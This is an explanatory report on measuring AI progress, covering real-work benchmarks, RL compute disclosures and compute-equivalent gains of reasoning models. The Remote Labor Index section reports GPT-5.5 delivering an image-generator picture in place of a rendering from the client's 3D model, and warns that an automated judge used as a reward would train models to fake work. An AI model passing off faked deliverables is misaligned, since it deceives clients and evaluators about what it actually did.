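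Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on ECI. If the tasks and grading stayed the same between the two rounds, Anthropic's best score rose by about 17 points while OpenAI's did not change.

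One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained more heavily for the kinds of task in ECI's benchmarks. Another is that a single index can hide different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found this in the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed by 3 points on software engineering. Epoch AI's office tasks include little competition mathematics, so a lead in mathematics would not help much on them.

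The failure on every task is also partly due to how Epoch AI selects tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look unsolved, so researchers who want to measure progress need to keep the solved tasks in the average.

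### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger and more varied sample of paid work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's instructions, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The projects come from real commissions, which Epoch AI considers more realistic than the expert-written tasks in two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

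| Date of result | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic. The results for earlier models, including the launch figure, appear in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, which co-created the index.

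The best rate rose by 13 points in just under eight months and then by 25 points in about five. In log-odds, progress was rapid but steady, with an increase of about 2.0 in the first period and 1.3 in the second, or roughly 0.25 a month in both. The latest rise looks much faster in points because scores that follow an S-shaped curve rise slowly near the bottom and faster in the middle.

Progress on the index is hard to express as the length of task that models can complete, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. Models often fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some programming and digital art projects in minutes when a person would need hours.

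### How much targeting can explain

The best score on freelance projects rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. It should have stayed almost flat if developers had improved their models only at the tasks in popular benchmarks. A company would also find it hard to train a model for this test with ordinary reinforcement learning, because no program can reliably grade the work. The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human results for four earlier models. The automated judge then credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 with 18.8%, more than double the human judges' figures.

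The automated judge failed because it had to open professional software and inspect the work, which current AI models do poorly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude. A developer who used such a judge as a reward would risk training AI models to fake their work.

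Companies can still target office work more broadly by paying professionals to write tasks and grading criteria, or by training models to operate the same design software. Some of the gain on the Remote Labor Index may come from this kind of training, but a skill that works across architecture, audio and animation is much more general than one that helps on a single benchmark.

Games offer another small test of transfer. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models took six months to go from struggling at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game from the previous decade, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Models know a lot about that game from their training data, so Epoch AI also tested the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games in the sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the model didn't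 necessarily play better, but its skill did not depend only on knowledge of the older game.

Scores on real work are low but rising quickly, which is possible because a demanding standard can keep scores low for years even as models improve fast. The evidence suggests that training aimed at particular benchmarks inflates gains on them, sometimes by a lot, but that much of the recent improvement extends beyond those benchmarks. It doesn't show how much of the gains comes from targeting and how much from broader improvement, because no one has tested the same models on both benchmarks and real work with equal practice for each.

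### Obstacles to a yearly rate

Tests on real work are expensive to build and run. The 100 tasks in FrontierCode 1.1's main set represent more than 4,000 hours of expert labour, at 40 hours a task. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, so running one model could cost $36,000, not including the cost of judging the results. These costs discourage researchers from retesting old models whenever the tools change.

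They also keep the tests small. The launch score of 2.5% represents six successful projects out of 240, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 5.4%. The rise to 41.3% could therefore be from eightfold to 36-fold, even if the later figure is exact. A few unusual tasks matter even more in Epoch AI's set of 11. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average difference would be 6 points. A gap of 17 points would then probably be real, but one of 5 points could easily be luck.

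Grading adds uncertainty. People disagree about what work is acceptable, and automated graders disagree with people more than people disagree with one another. The Center for AI Safety cites OpenAI's finding that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about 5 points less often than experts agreed with one another. An automated grader can still rank models correctly, as the one for the Remote Labor Index mostly did. But a rate of progress depends on how far apart models are, and that grader would have shown a sixfold improvement from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, while human graders found a 2.5-fold improvement.

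Changes in tools can also look like progress in models. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software and a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The new setup makes the test closer to how people use the models, but it may account for part of the rise in results since October 2025.

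Mercor (2026), which produces APEX-Agents, found that clearer task instructions raised scores overall in a new version of the benchmark. It also distinguishes tasks that a model solves at least once in four attempts from those it solves every time. As with pass@k, the measured gain depends on which figure a researcher tracks. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, solving 56.3% of tasks all four times, but some comparable models solved more tasks at least once.

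The choice of work can reverse a ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite weak results in software engineering. Nine days earlier, Epoch AI had put it well behind Fable 5.2.

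## Disclosures and estimates of reinforcement learning compute

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, a researcher needs a reliable benchmark score and the amount of compute used to train the model that achieved it. Reinforcement learning compute is harder to count than pretraining compute, and companies publish it much less often.

### What has to be counted

Reinforcement learning uses compute in three steps. The model generates rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. A short program, a set of software tests or a second language model then grades them, and the training program updates the model. Developers also use compute to generate synthetic training data with other models, and for small trial runs and runs that fail.

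Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the compute of a single run into three parts:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward,

for generating rollouts, updating the model and running any grading models. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using roughly the same total compute with different kinds of reward. When simple rules graded the answers, the runs with the highest reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, the figure was about 44%, partly because the grader used up some of the budget. The experiments cover one model family and a few training runs, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. But they show why a single total is hard to interpret, and Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers publish the parts as well.

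### A worked estimate

Let N be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N, of which 2N goes on processing it and 4N on working out how to adjust the parameters. If the developer trains once on each of T generated tokens,

C ≈ 2NT + 6NT = 8NT.

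DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters. Reinforcement learning on an assumed 10¹² tokens would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning would add about 9% to pretraining compute.

The formula leaves out several uses of compute. Many recipes also run a reference model, an earlier copy used to keep the trained model from changing too much. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts another 2N per token for this, which would raise the 9% to 11%. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, takes more compute as the text gets longer. The formula also omits grading models, test programs and rollouts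 that the developer generates but never trains on.

It also doesn't account for idle hardware. Chips may wait for the longest rollouts to finish or for tests to run, and generating text one token at a time uses them inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Across the combined range of 1–20%, the FLOP estimate for the same number of chip-hours could vary 20-fold.

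### An outside estimate of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek later published enough detail to check one early estimate. Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* estimated the compute for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI inferred about 8,000 updates and an average rollout of 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek had not published the number of rollouts per update, so Epoch AI used the settings from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each. These numbers gave about 2 trillion tokens, 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and a cost of around $1 million. Epoch AI was least certain about the number of questions, which it thought could easily be half as high.

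The true number was far lower. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report 32 questions with 16 attempts each, which makes 512 rollouts per update instead of 65,536. There were 10,400 updates. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and to 65,536 afterwards. Even if every rollout had reached the limit, the total would have been

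512 × (8,200 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 65,536) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens,

a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. With an average of 4,000 tokens, it would have been about a hundredth.

Epoch AI's cost estimate was closer. The paper's supplementary material gives 101,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero, or $202,000 at $2 an hour, about a fifth of the estimate. Epoch AI also assumed that the chips would run as efficiently as in pretraining, so its errors partly cancelled out. By the 8NT formula, the chips did between a twentieth and a half as much calculation per hour as in pretraining. R1-Zero took 3.8% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining, so it probably used less than 2% as many FLOP.

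Epoch AI's method was sound, but its FLOP estimate was at least ten times too high because one setting was unpublished. Outsiders know even less about how most leading models were trained.

### What companies have disclosed

The table lists public information on DeepSeek's models and others. The figures for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes xAI's chart for Grok 4. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a lower limit for that model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) relays a statement by Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, about its model Composer 1.5.

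| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2%, all post-training | Company's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5.5%, all post-training | Company's chip-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | under 1%, reinforcement learning | Company's chip-hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | under 0.01%, reinforcement learning | Epoch AI's estimate from training settings |
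| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 100%, reinforcement learning | Chart in a launch video |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | over 10%, all post-training | Company's statement |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | over 100%, reinforcement learning | Company's statement, second-hand |

DeepSeek's chip-hours for V3 and R1 are the most reliable of these figures. The Llama-Nemotron estimate starts from a published 140,000 hours on H100 chips, but Epoch AI had to assume that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. That gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas assuming 5% would give only 2.5 × 10²². For Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplied 90 updates by 64 problems, 8 attempts and an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, a figure it read off a graph.

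OpenAI has published only a relative figure. A chart from the launch of o3 shows ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly reinforcement learning compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on the AIME. If the axis showed total training compute, a model with so little would probably have failed almost every question.

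Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the reinforcement learning stage was enough for huge gains. He did not say whether he meant a particular model. A year later, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) described the leading companies as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning. Such statements make clear that reinforcement learning compute is growing, but they are too vague to yield a growth rate.

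### Where to draw the line

Even with complete records, the figure for a model's reinforcement learning compute would depend on which stages are counted. DeepSeek lists 41,000 chip-hours for R1, but R1's training also used examples generated by R1-Zero. Adding R1-Zero and the creation of the fine-tuning data brings the total to 147,000, and adding the training of the base model brings it to about 2.9 million. These totals exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

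A model's compute total can also leave out the compute used to train other models whose outputs it learned from. V3's post-training total is only 5,000 chip-hours, but it excludes the training of the R1 models that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. Similarly, Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from answers written by R1, and Phi-4-reasoning from answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts media reports that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If that were true, R1 would also have depended on compute that OpenAI used to train its models.

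*DeepSeek-V3.2* raises the same problem within one company. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained the final model on their answers and ran more reinforcement learning. The paper does not specify whether the "over 10%" includes the specialists. Before post-training, DeepSeek also continued pretraining on about 946 billion tokens, 6.4% as many as in V3's original pretraining, to adapt the model to a less compute-intensive form of attention. The share would change considerably depending on whether this stage counts as pretraining or post-training.

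Exploratory work uses even more compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including pretraining, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. These estimates are rough. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. If a company runs hundreds of experiments to find a better recipe, the final run can use little compute even though finding the recipe took a lot.

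Counting pretraining compute also changes the size of a measured gain. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) plots the same training runs against compute both with and without their shared pretraining. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, the old recipe then needs 10 units of reinforcement learning, and a new recipe reaches the same score with 5. The gain is 2x in reinforcement learning compute but only 110/105, or 1.05x, in total compute. Both figures are correct, but if one company reports the first and another reports the second, their equal gains will look different.

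### How unknown compute affects the measured rate

For a post-training recipe, the compute-equivalent gain is again C′/C, the compute the old recipe would have needed divided by the compute the new one used. If M and g are these two amounts, each divided by the compute of the old run, then

improvement in the recipe = M / g.

Suppose the old recipe would have needed 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the new model's score. If actual compute rose 3x, the recipe improved about 33x. If it rose 10x, the recipe improved 10x, and if it rose 100x, the recipe did not improve. An outsider who knows only the two models' scores cannot tell these cases apart. An error in estimated compute growth changes the estimated improvement by the same factor, so a tenfold overestimate of growth makes the improvement look ten times too small.

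DeepSeek's models show how large the error can be. If V3.2's post-training took 10% of the FLOP of V3's pretraining, it used about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly more than half of Epoch AI's early estimate for R1-Zero, but about five times the most that DeepSeek's published settings for R1-Zero allow under the 8NT formula. If M were 100, the improvement from R1-Zero to V3.2 would be about 185x using Epoch AI's estimate and 19x using the maximum from the published settings.

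Some errors don't affect g, such as overestimating the chips' efficiency by the same factor for both models. OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 is therefore more useful here than a rough absolute figure for either model, provided OpenAI counted both the same way. But M is still unknown, because OpenAI has not published what o1's recipe would have achieved with o3's compute.

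### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

Ord gives a reason to expect that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of compute. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information a model receives in each kind of training. In pretraining, every token tells the model something. Identifying one token out of a large vocabulary takes up to 16 bits of information, and Ord estimates that about 3 of these are still new to the model late in training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

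H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The information from a pass-or-fail attempt peaks at 1 bit, when the chance of success p is 50%. At 1% or 99%, it is 0.08 bits. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens at most 0.000001. Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the available information per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. It falls further as companies train models on longer tasks.

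Ord also sees poor returns in OpenAI's published curves. By his reading, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, a rise half as steep as that from letting the model reason for longer. He estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much pretraining compute.

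The argument about bits is weaker than the large ratio makes it seem, for several reasons Ord acknowledges. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and in pretraining models may learn much less. Rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since learning how to solve a problem is worth more than learning the exact wording of a careless online comment.

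R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, even though the grades on its answers contained at most 0.7 megabytes of information, at one bit for each of 5.3 million rollouts. The base model had probably already learned much of the necessary mathematics in pretraining, so reinforcement learning mainly had to make it use that knowledge reliably, which can take little information.

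Ord's explanation for such successes is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. R1-Zero partly fits this explanation, because Guo and colleagues found it weak at writing and general questions. But DeepSeek trained it only on tasks with checkable answers, and companies have since used many more kinds of task. The large gains on varied freelance projects in 2026 also count against a very narrow effect, although better pretraining may have produced some of those gains.

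Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the scaling estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, which contain only a few points, so the slopes are uncertain. Slopes can also change with the training recipe. In one open experiment at much smaller scale, a better recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to save compute on o1 and o3 while reinforcement learning was a small part of total compute, and Epoch AI thinks that better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

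Findings also differ on how much of a training budget should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the share should grow as total compute grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best share rises at first and then falls. Both rely on setups far simpler than a frontier training run, so neither establishes whether the returns Ord estimated will hold at that scale.

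### Why large gains can look like cheap algorithmic progress

If Ord is right about the slope, improvements to a recipe will look very large when researchers convert them into compute. On his reading of the o1 curve, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points on the AIME, so a new recipe that adds 16 points at the same compute would count as a 10x gain. If the old curve had been twice as steep, the same 16 points would count as only 3.2x. A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that the old method made poor use of extra compute, rather than that the new one is exceptionally good.

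Gains can also look algorithmic when the extra compute is small compared with pretraining. In Ord's hypothetical example, reinforcement learning grows from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3, which raises total training compute by only 9%. A researcher who used total compute, as in the standard method for pretraining, would credit almost all of the improvement to better algorithms, even though the company had used ten times as much compute in the stage that probably produced most of it.

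Such growth adds little to total training compute at first. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly 10. If the disclosures for Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 are accurate, some companies have already reached this point. The fast gains of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be due in large part to a one-time expansion from a very small base, and a researcher who extrapolates them as a rate of algorithmic progress could overestimate how much a company would gain with its compute held fixed.

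## Comparing a reasoning model with its likely predecessor

Outsiders rarely know how much reinforcement learning compute went into a reasoning model, but they can compare the model with the one it was probably built from. In 2025 Epoch AI did this for some of the first reasoning models, estimating how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one's score. This estimate is the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, which combines fine-tuning on worked reasoning with reinforcement learning.

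### Epoch AI's method and results

Epoch AI started with one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and collected each model's benchmark score and estimated pretraining compute. It then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to these points. A simple version is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C))),

where C is pretraining compute and b is the slope, the number of log-odds units that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Next, Epoch AI paired a reasoning model with its likely predecessor and used the curve in reverse, to find the compute at which it reaches the reasoning model's score. Dividing this by the predecessor's training compute gives the gain.

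The gain of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimates from GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Epoch AI could not make the same comparison for most other companies because it had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

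The gain also depends on the benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the Claude models gained more on MATH Level 5. Some of this variation is probably noise, because if one kind of mathematics suited reasoning models better, both companies' models should have gained more on the same benchmark.

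Epoch AI also looked at all the benchmarks in its database that included such pairs of models. About a tenth showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. There was little or no gain on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Epoch AI suggests that such tasks are harder to optimise for, partly because a program can't easily check creative writing. But reasoning models did well on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, so this explanation doesn't cover every case. Reasoning models might show no gain more often on a broader sample of human work that included more tasks that are hard to check.

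### How much depends on the slope

If the predecessor lies exactly on the fitted curve, the calculation simplifies to

gain = 10^((log-odds of new score − log-odds of old score) / b).

Suppose the predecessor scores 50% and the reasoning model 74%. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.05. With a slope of 1.1 per tenfold increase in compute, this gain equals a 0.95 order-of-magnitude increase in compute, or about 9x. With a slope of 0.8, it equals about 20x.

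A small error in a single score could change the slope by that much. Suppose the curve is fitted to the predecessor and one earlier model trained with a tenth of the compute. The slope is 1.1 if the earlier model scored 25% and 0.8 if it scored 31%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error of a score in this range is about 3 points. The chance selection of questions could therefore raise the estimated gain from 9x to 20x. More models in the family would reduce the error, but no company has released many models with known compute.

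Older models also provide little information about the slope when they are mostly guessing. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options, and in Epoch AI's data for all companies, most models trained on less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little or no better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 24-point rise in the example would be equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute.

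A compute-equivalent gain requires a curve that represents one particular old method, and the curve for a single family comes closer to that. The curve for all companies has many more points but mixes models with different data and methods. Neither curve is clearly right, and in this example their estimates differ by a factor of 11.

The predecessor may also lie off the curve. If the curve predicts 44% for its compute but it scores 50%, dividing by its compute gives a gain of about 15x instead of 9x, because the predecessor's own efficiency is counted as part of its successor's gain. Ignoring the compute used for reasoning training causes a smaller error. Epoch AI thinks these reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. Counting the full 20% would lower 9x to 7.5x.

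### Whether the pairs share a base model

OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, though Kaplan cites nearly equal pretraining losses, which make it more plausible. Epoch AI also compared o3 with GPT-4o, but it was least sure about o3, which might have been built on GPT-4.1. If o3 had a better base model, the method would count that improvement as a gain from reasoning training.

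For Claude, Epoch AI assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet with some added reasoning training. Its main evidence was that Anthropic describes 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking turned off, as an upgrade of the earlier model. But an upgrade could also include many other changes, such as newer data or better training on examples.

The order of two models can be unclear even when their base model is known. DeepSeek post-trained V3 partly on outputs from an early version of R1, although V3 looks like R1's predecessor because both come from V3-Base and V3 was released first. DeepSeek had made the early R1 from an older model, V2.5. Through this training on another model's outputs, called distillation, the finished V3 already contained some of what reasoning training had taught the early R1.

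Distillation into V3 makes the measured gain too small. Suppose distillation raised V3's score from 40% to 50%, and R1 scores 74%. With a slope of 1.1, R1's gain is 9x over V3 but would be about 21x over an undistilled V3. Comparing R1 with the base model would avoid the distillation, but the gain would then include the effect of ordinary instruction training. R1 was also fine-tuned on examples, which not everyone would call reasoning training.

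Other researchers have nevertheless used V3 as R1's non-reasoning counterpart. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared R1 with V3 on puzzles, and it also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on and off. Both Claude modes use the same parameters and have had the same reasoning training, so the difference between them comes only from thinking before answering. The difference between R1 and V3 also reflects differences in their training.

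### The effect of longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, which let Epoch AI estimate how much of the gain over 3.5 Sonnet came from training and how much from longer thinking. It attributed the gain with thinking off to training, and the further gain with thinking on to longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain would be about 3.2x from each.

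3.7 Sonnet wrote 2–3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking turned off. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10–20, so the full difference was roughly 20–60 times. Part of the effect attributed to training therefore comes from longer answers.

A hypothetical example shows how this could change the split. Suppose the old model scores 50% with 400 tokens per answer. The new model scores 63% with 1,000 tokens when thinking is off, and 74% with 15,000 tokens when it is on. With a slope of 1.1, training appears to give a 3x gain. If the new model's log-odds rise steadily with the logarithm of answer length, it would score about 59% with 400 tokens, and the gain from training at equal length would be about 2x.

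Even this doesn't completely isolate the effect of training, because training is also what makes long reasoning useful. The old model would probably not reach 74% just by writing 15,000 tokens. Someone who wants to know what a model can do regardless of cost might count the whole gain as progress in training, while a company that pays for every token has good reason to compare models at equal length.

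Turning thinking off also doesn't remove what the model has learned from reasoning training. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a reasoning model skip its thinking stage and go straight to a solution. At similar token budgets, this generally gave better results than normal thinking, especially below about 3,000 tokens. On theorem-proving benchmarks, it matched normal thinking with 3.3–3.7 times fewer tokens. So some of the advantage of extended thinking in ordinary comparisons comes from the extra tokens rather than the thinking stage.

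The same setting can also produce very different amounts of reasoning in different companies' models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models on moral questions with reasoning turned on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 used 84 and Qwen3.5-397B used 2,639. Mathematics problems would probably need more, but the 80-fold range shows that a researcher has to count tokens rather than rely on the names of the settings.

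Newer models may make the problem worse. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 benefited from longer thinking only up to the longest lengths they had used in training. In the past year, companies have started making models that keep improving beyond that point, at least in some fields. If so, testers can measure an early model's gain at its maximum score, but a newer model's gain may keep growing with more tokens, so they need to report it for a particular token budget.

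### Other improvements and the end of the curve

The GPT series improved through better methods as well as more compute. Fitting a curve to compute alone attributes all of this improvement to compute, which makes the slope too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too low. If the slope would have been 0.8 with unchanged methods but the fit gives 1.1, a true gain of 20x is estimated as 9x. Epoch AI warns of this underestimate, but unrelated improvements between the predecessor and the reasoning model raise the estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

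In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found with a much larger sample that the size of the problem depends on the benchmark. They used thousands of post-trained models, most of them open-weight, and fitted sigmoids to the best scores at each level of pretraining compute. They then tested whether a curve fitted to one period also described the next. It did for GPQA, but on MATH Level 5 newer models kept scoring higher at the same pretraining compute. Comparing a reasoning model with an old MATH Level 5 curve would therefore attribute to reasoning training whatever else had improved in the meantime.

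Their sample also supports using a sigmoid, which predicted the next period's models slightly better than a more flexible curve did. But they tested predictions only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Epoch AI's method has to extrapolate whenever a reasoning model outscores every ordinary model in its family, because the compute an ordinary model would need to match that score lies beyond the data.

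Extrapolation is especially risky near a benchmark's maximum score. Suppose errors in the answer key mean that the curve levels off at 90% instead of 100%, while the slope stays at 1.1. A rise from 50% to 74% is then worth about 15x instead of 9x, and a rise from 50% to 85% about 240x instead of 38x. Data from weaker models can't show which ceiling is right.

The calculated compute may also correspond to a training run that no company could carry out. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. Synthetic data could fill the gap, but it would probably change the curve. A gain of 10,000x mostly reflects the shape of the fitted curve, though a gain of 10x may still correspond to a feasible run.

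### Earlier post-training enhancements

Davidson and colleagues used the same inversion in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They reviewed published results for techniques such as step-by-step prompting, tool use and choosing among several answers. Most gave gains of more than 5x on at least one benchmark, and many gave more than 20x. Epoch AI's figure of about 10x for reasoning training is therefore not unusually large. Reasoning training may be different in that it helps on most benchmarks, while many of the earlier techniques helped on only some kinds of task. For example, Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, gained more than 20x on mathematics but nothing significant on translation.

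Some earlier estimates show that extrapolation can go badly wrong. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM models on carefully cleaned scientific text. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which implies a gain of more than 67x. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1,700x by fitting a straight line to score against the logarithm of compute. When Minerva submitted its most common answer out of many, the estimate rose to 1,200,000x. They considered some of these figures implausibly high and concluded that the real relationship probably wasn't linear.

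The choice of older models also affected the estimates. Step-by-step prompting, a forerunner of reasoning models, asks a model to write out its reasoning without any extra training. Davidson and colleagues first estimated its gain at more than 9x on many benchmarks, using Google's PaLM models. When they repeated the calculation with another company's models, they got only 1.2x to 2x on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth gave a meaningless 0.05x because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. One reason the PaLM estimates were higher is that Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so extra compute improved PaLM less than it should have and prompting looked more valuable by comparison. Another is that the other models' tasks involved less mathematics.

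Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which a new technique does best, so the figures as a group skew high. Multiplying them by the gain from reasoning training also wouldn't give a correct total. A model trained to reason step by step no longer needs a prompt telling it to do so, so the two gains overlap.

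### Why a single gain is not an annual rate

The 9x gain of o1 over GPT-4o measures the effect of introducing reasoning training once, so dividing it by the time between the two models doesn't give a meaningful rate. OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4o in May 2024 and presented o1 four months later. A 9x gain every four months would compound to 729x a year. But Epoch AI used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out after o1 was presented, so the time from GPT-4o to o1 would be negative.

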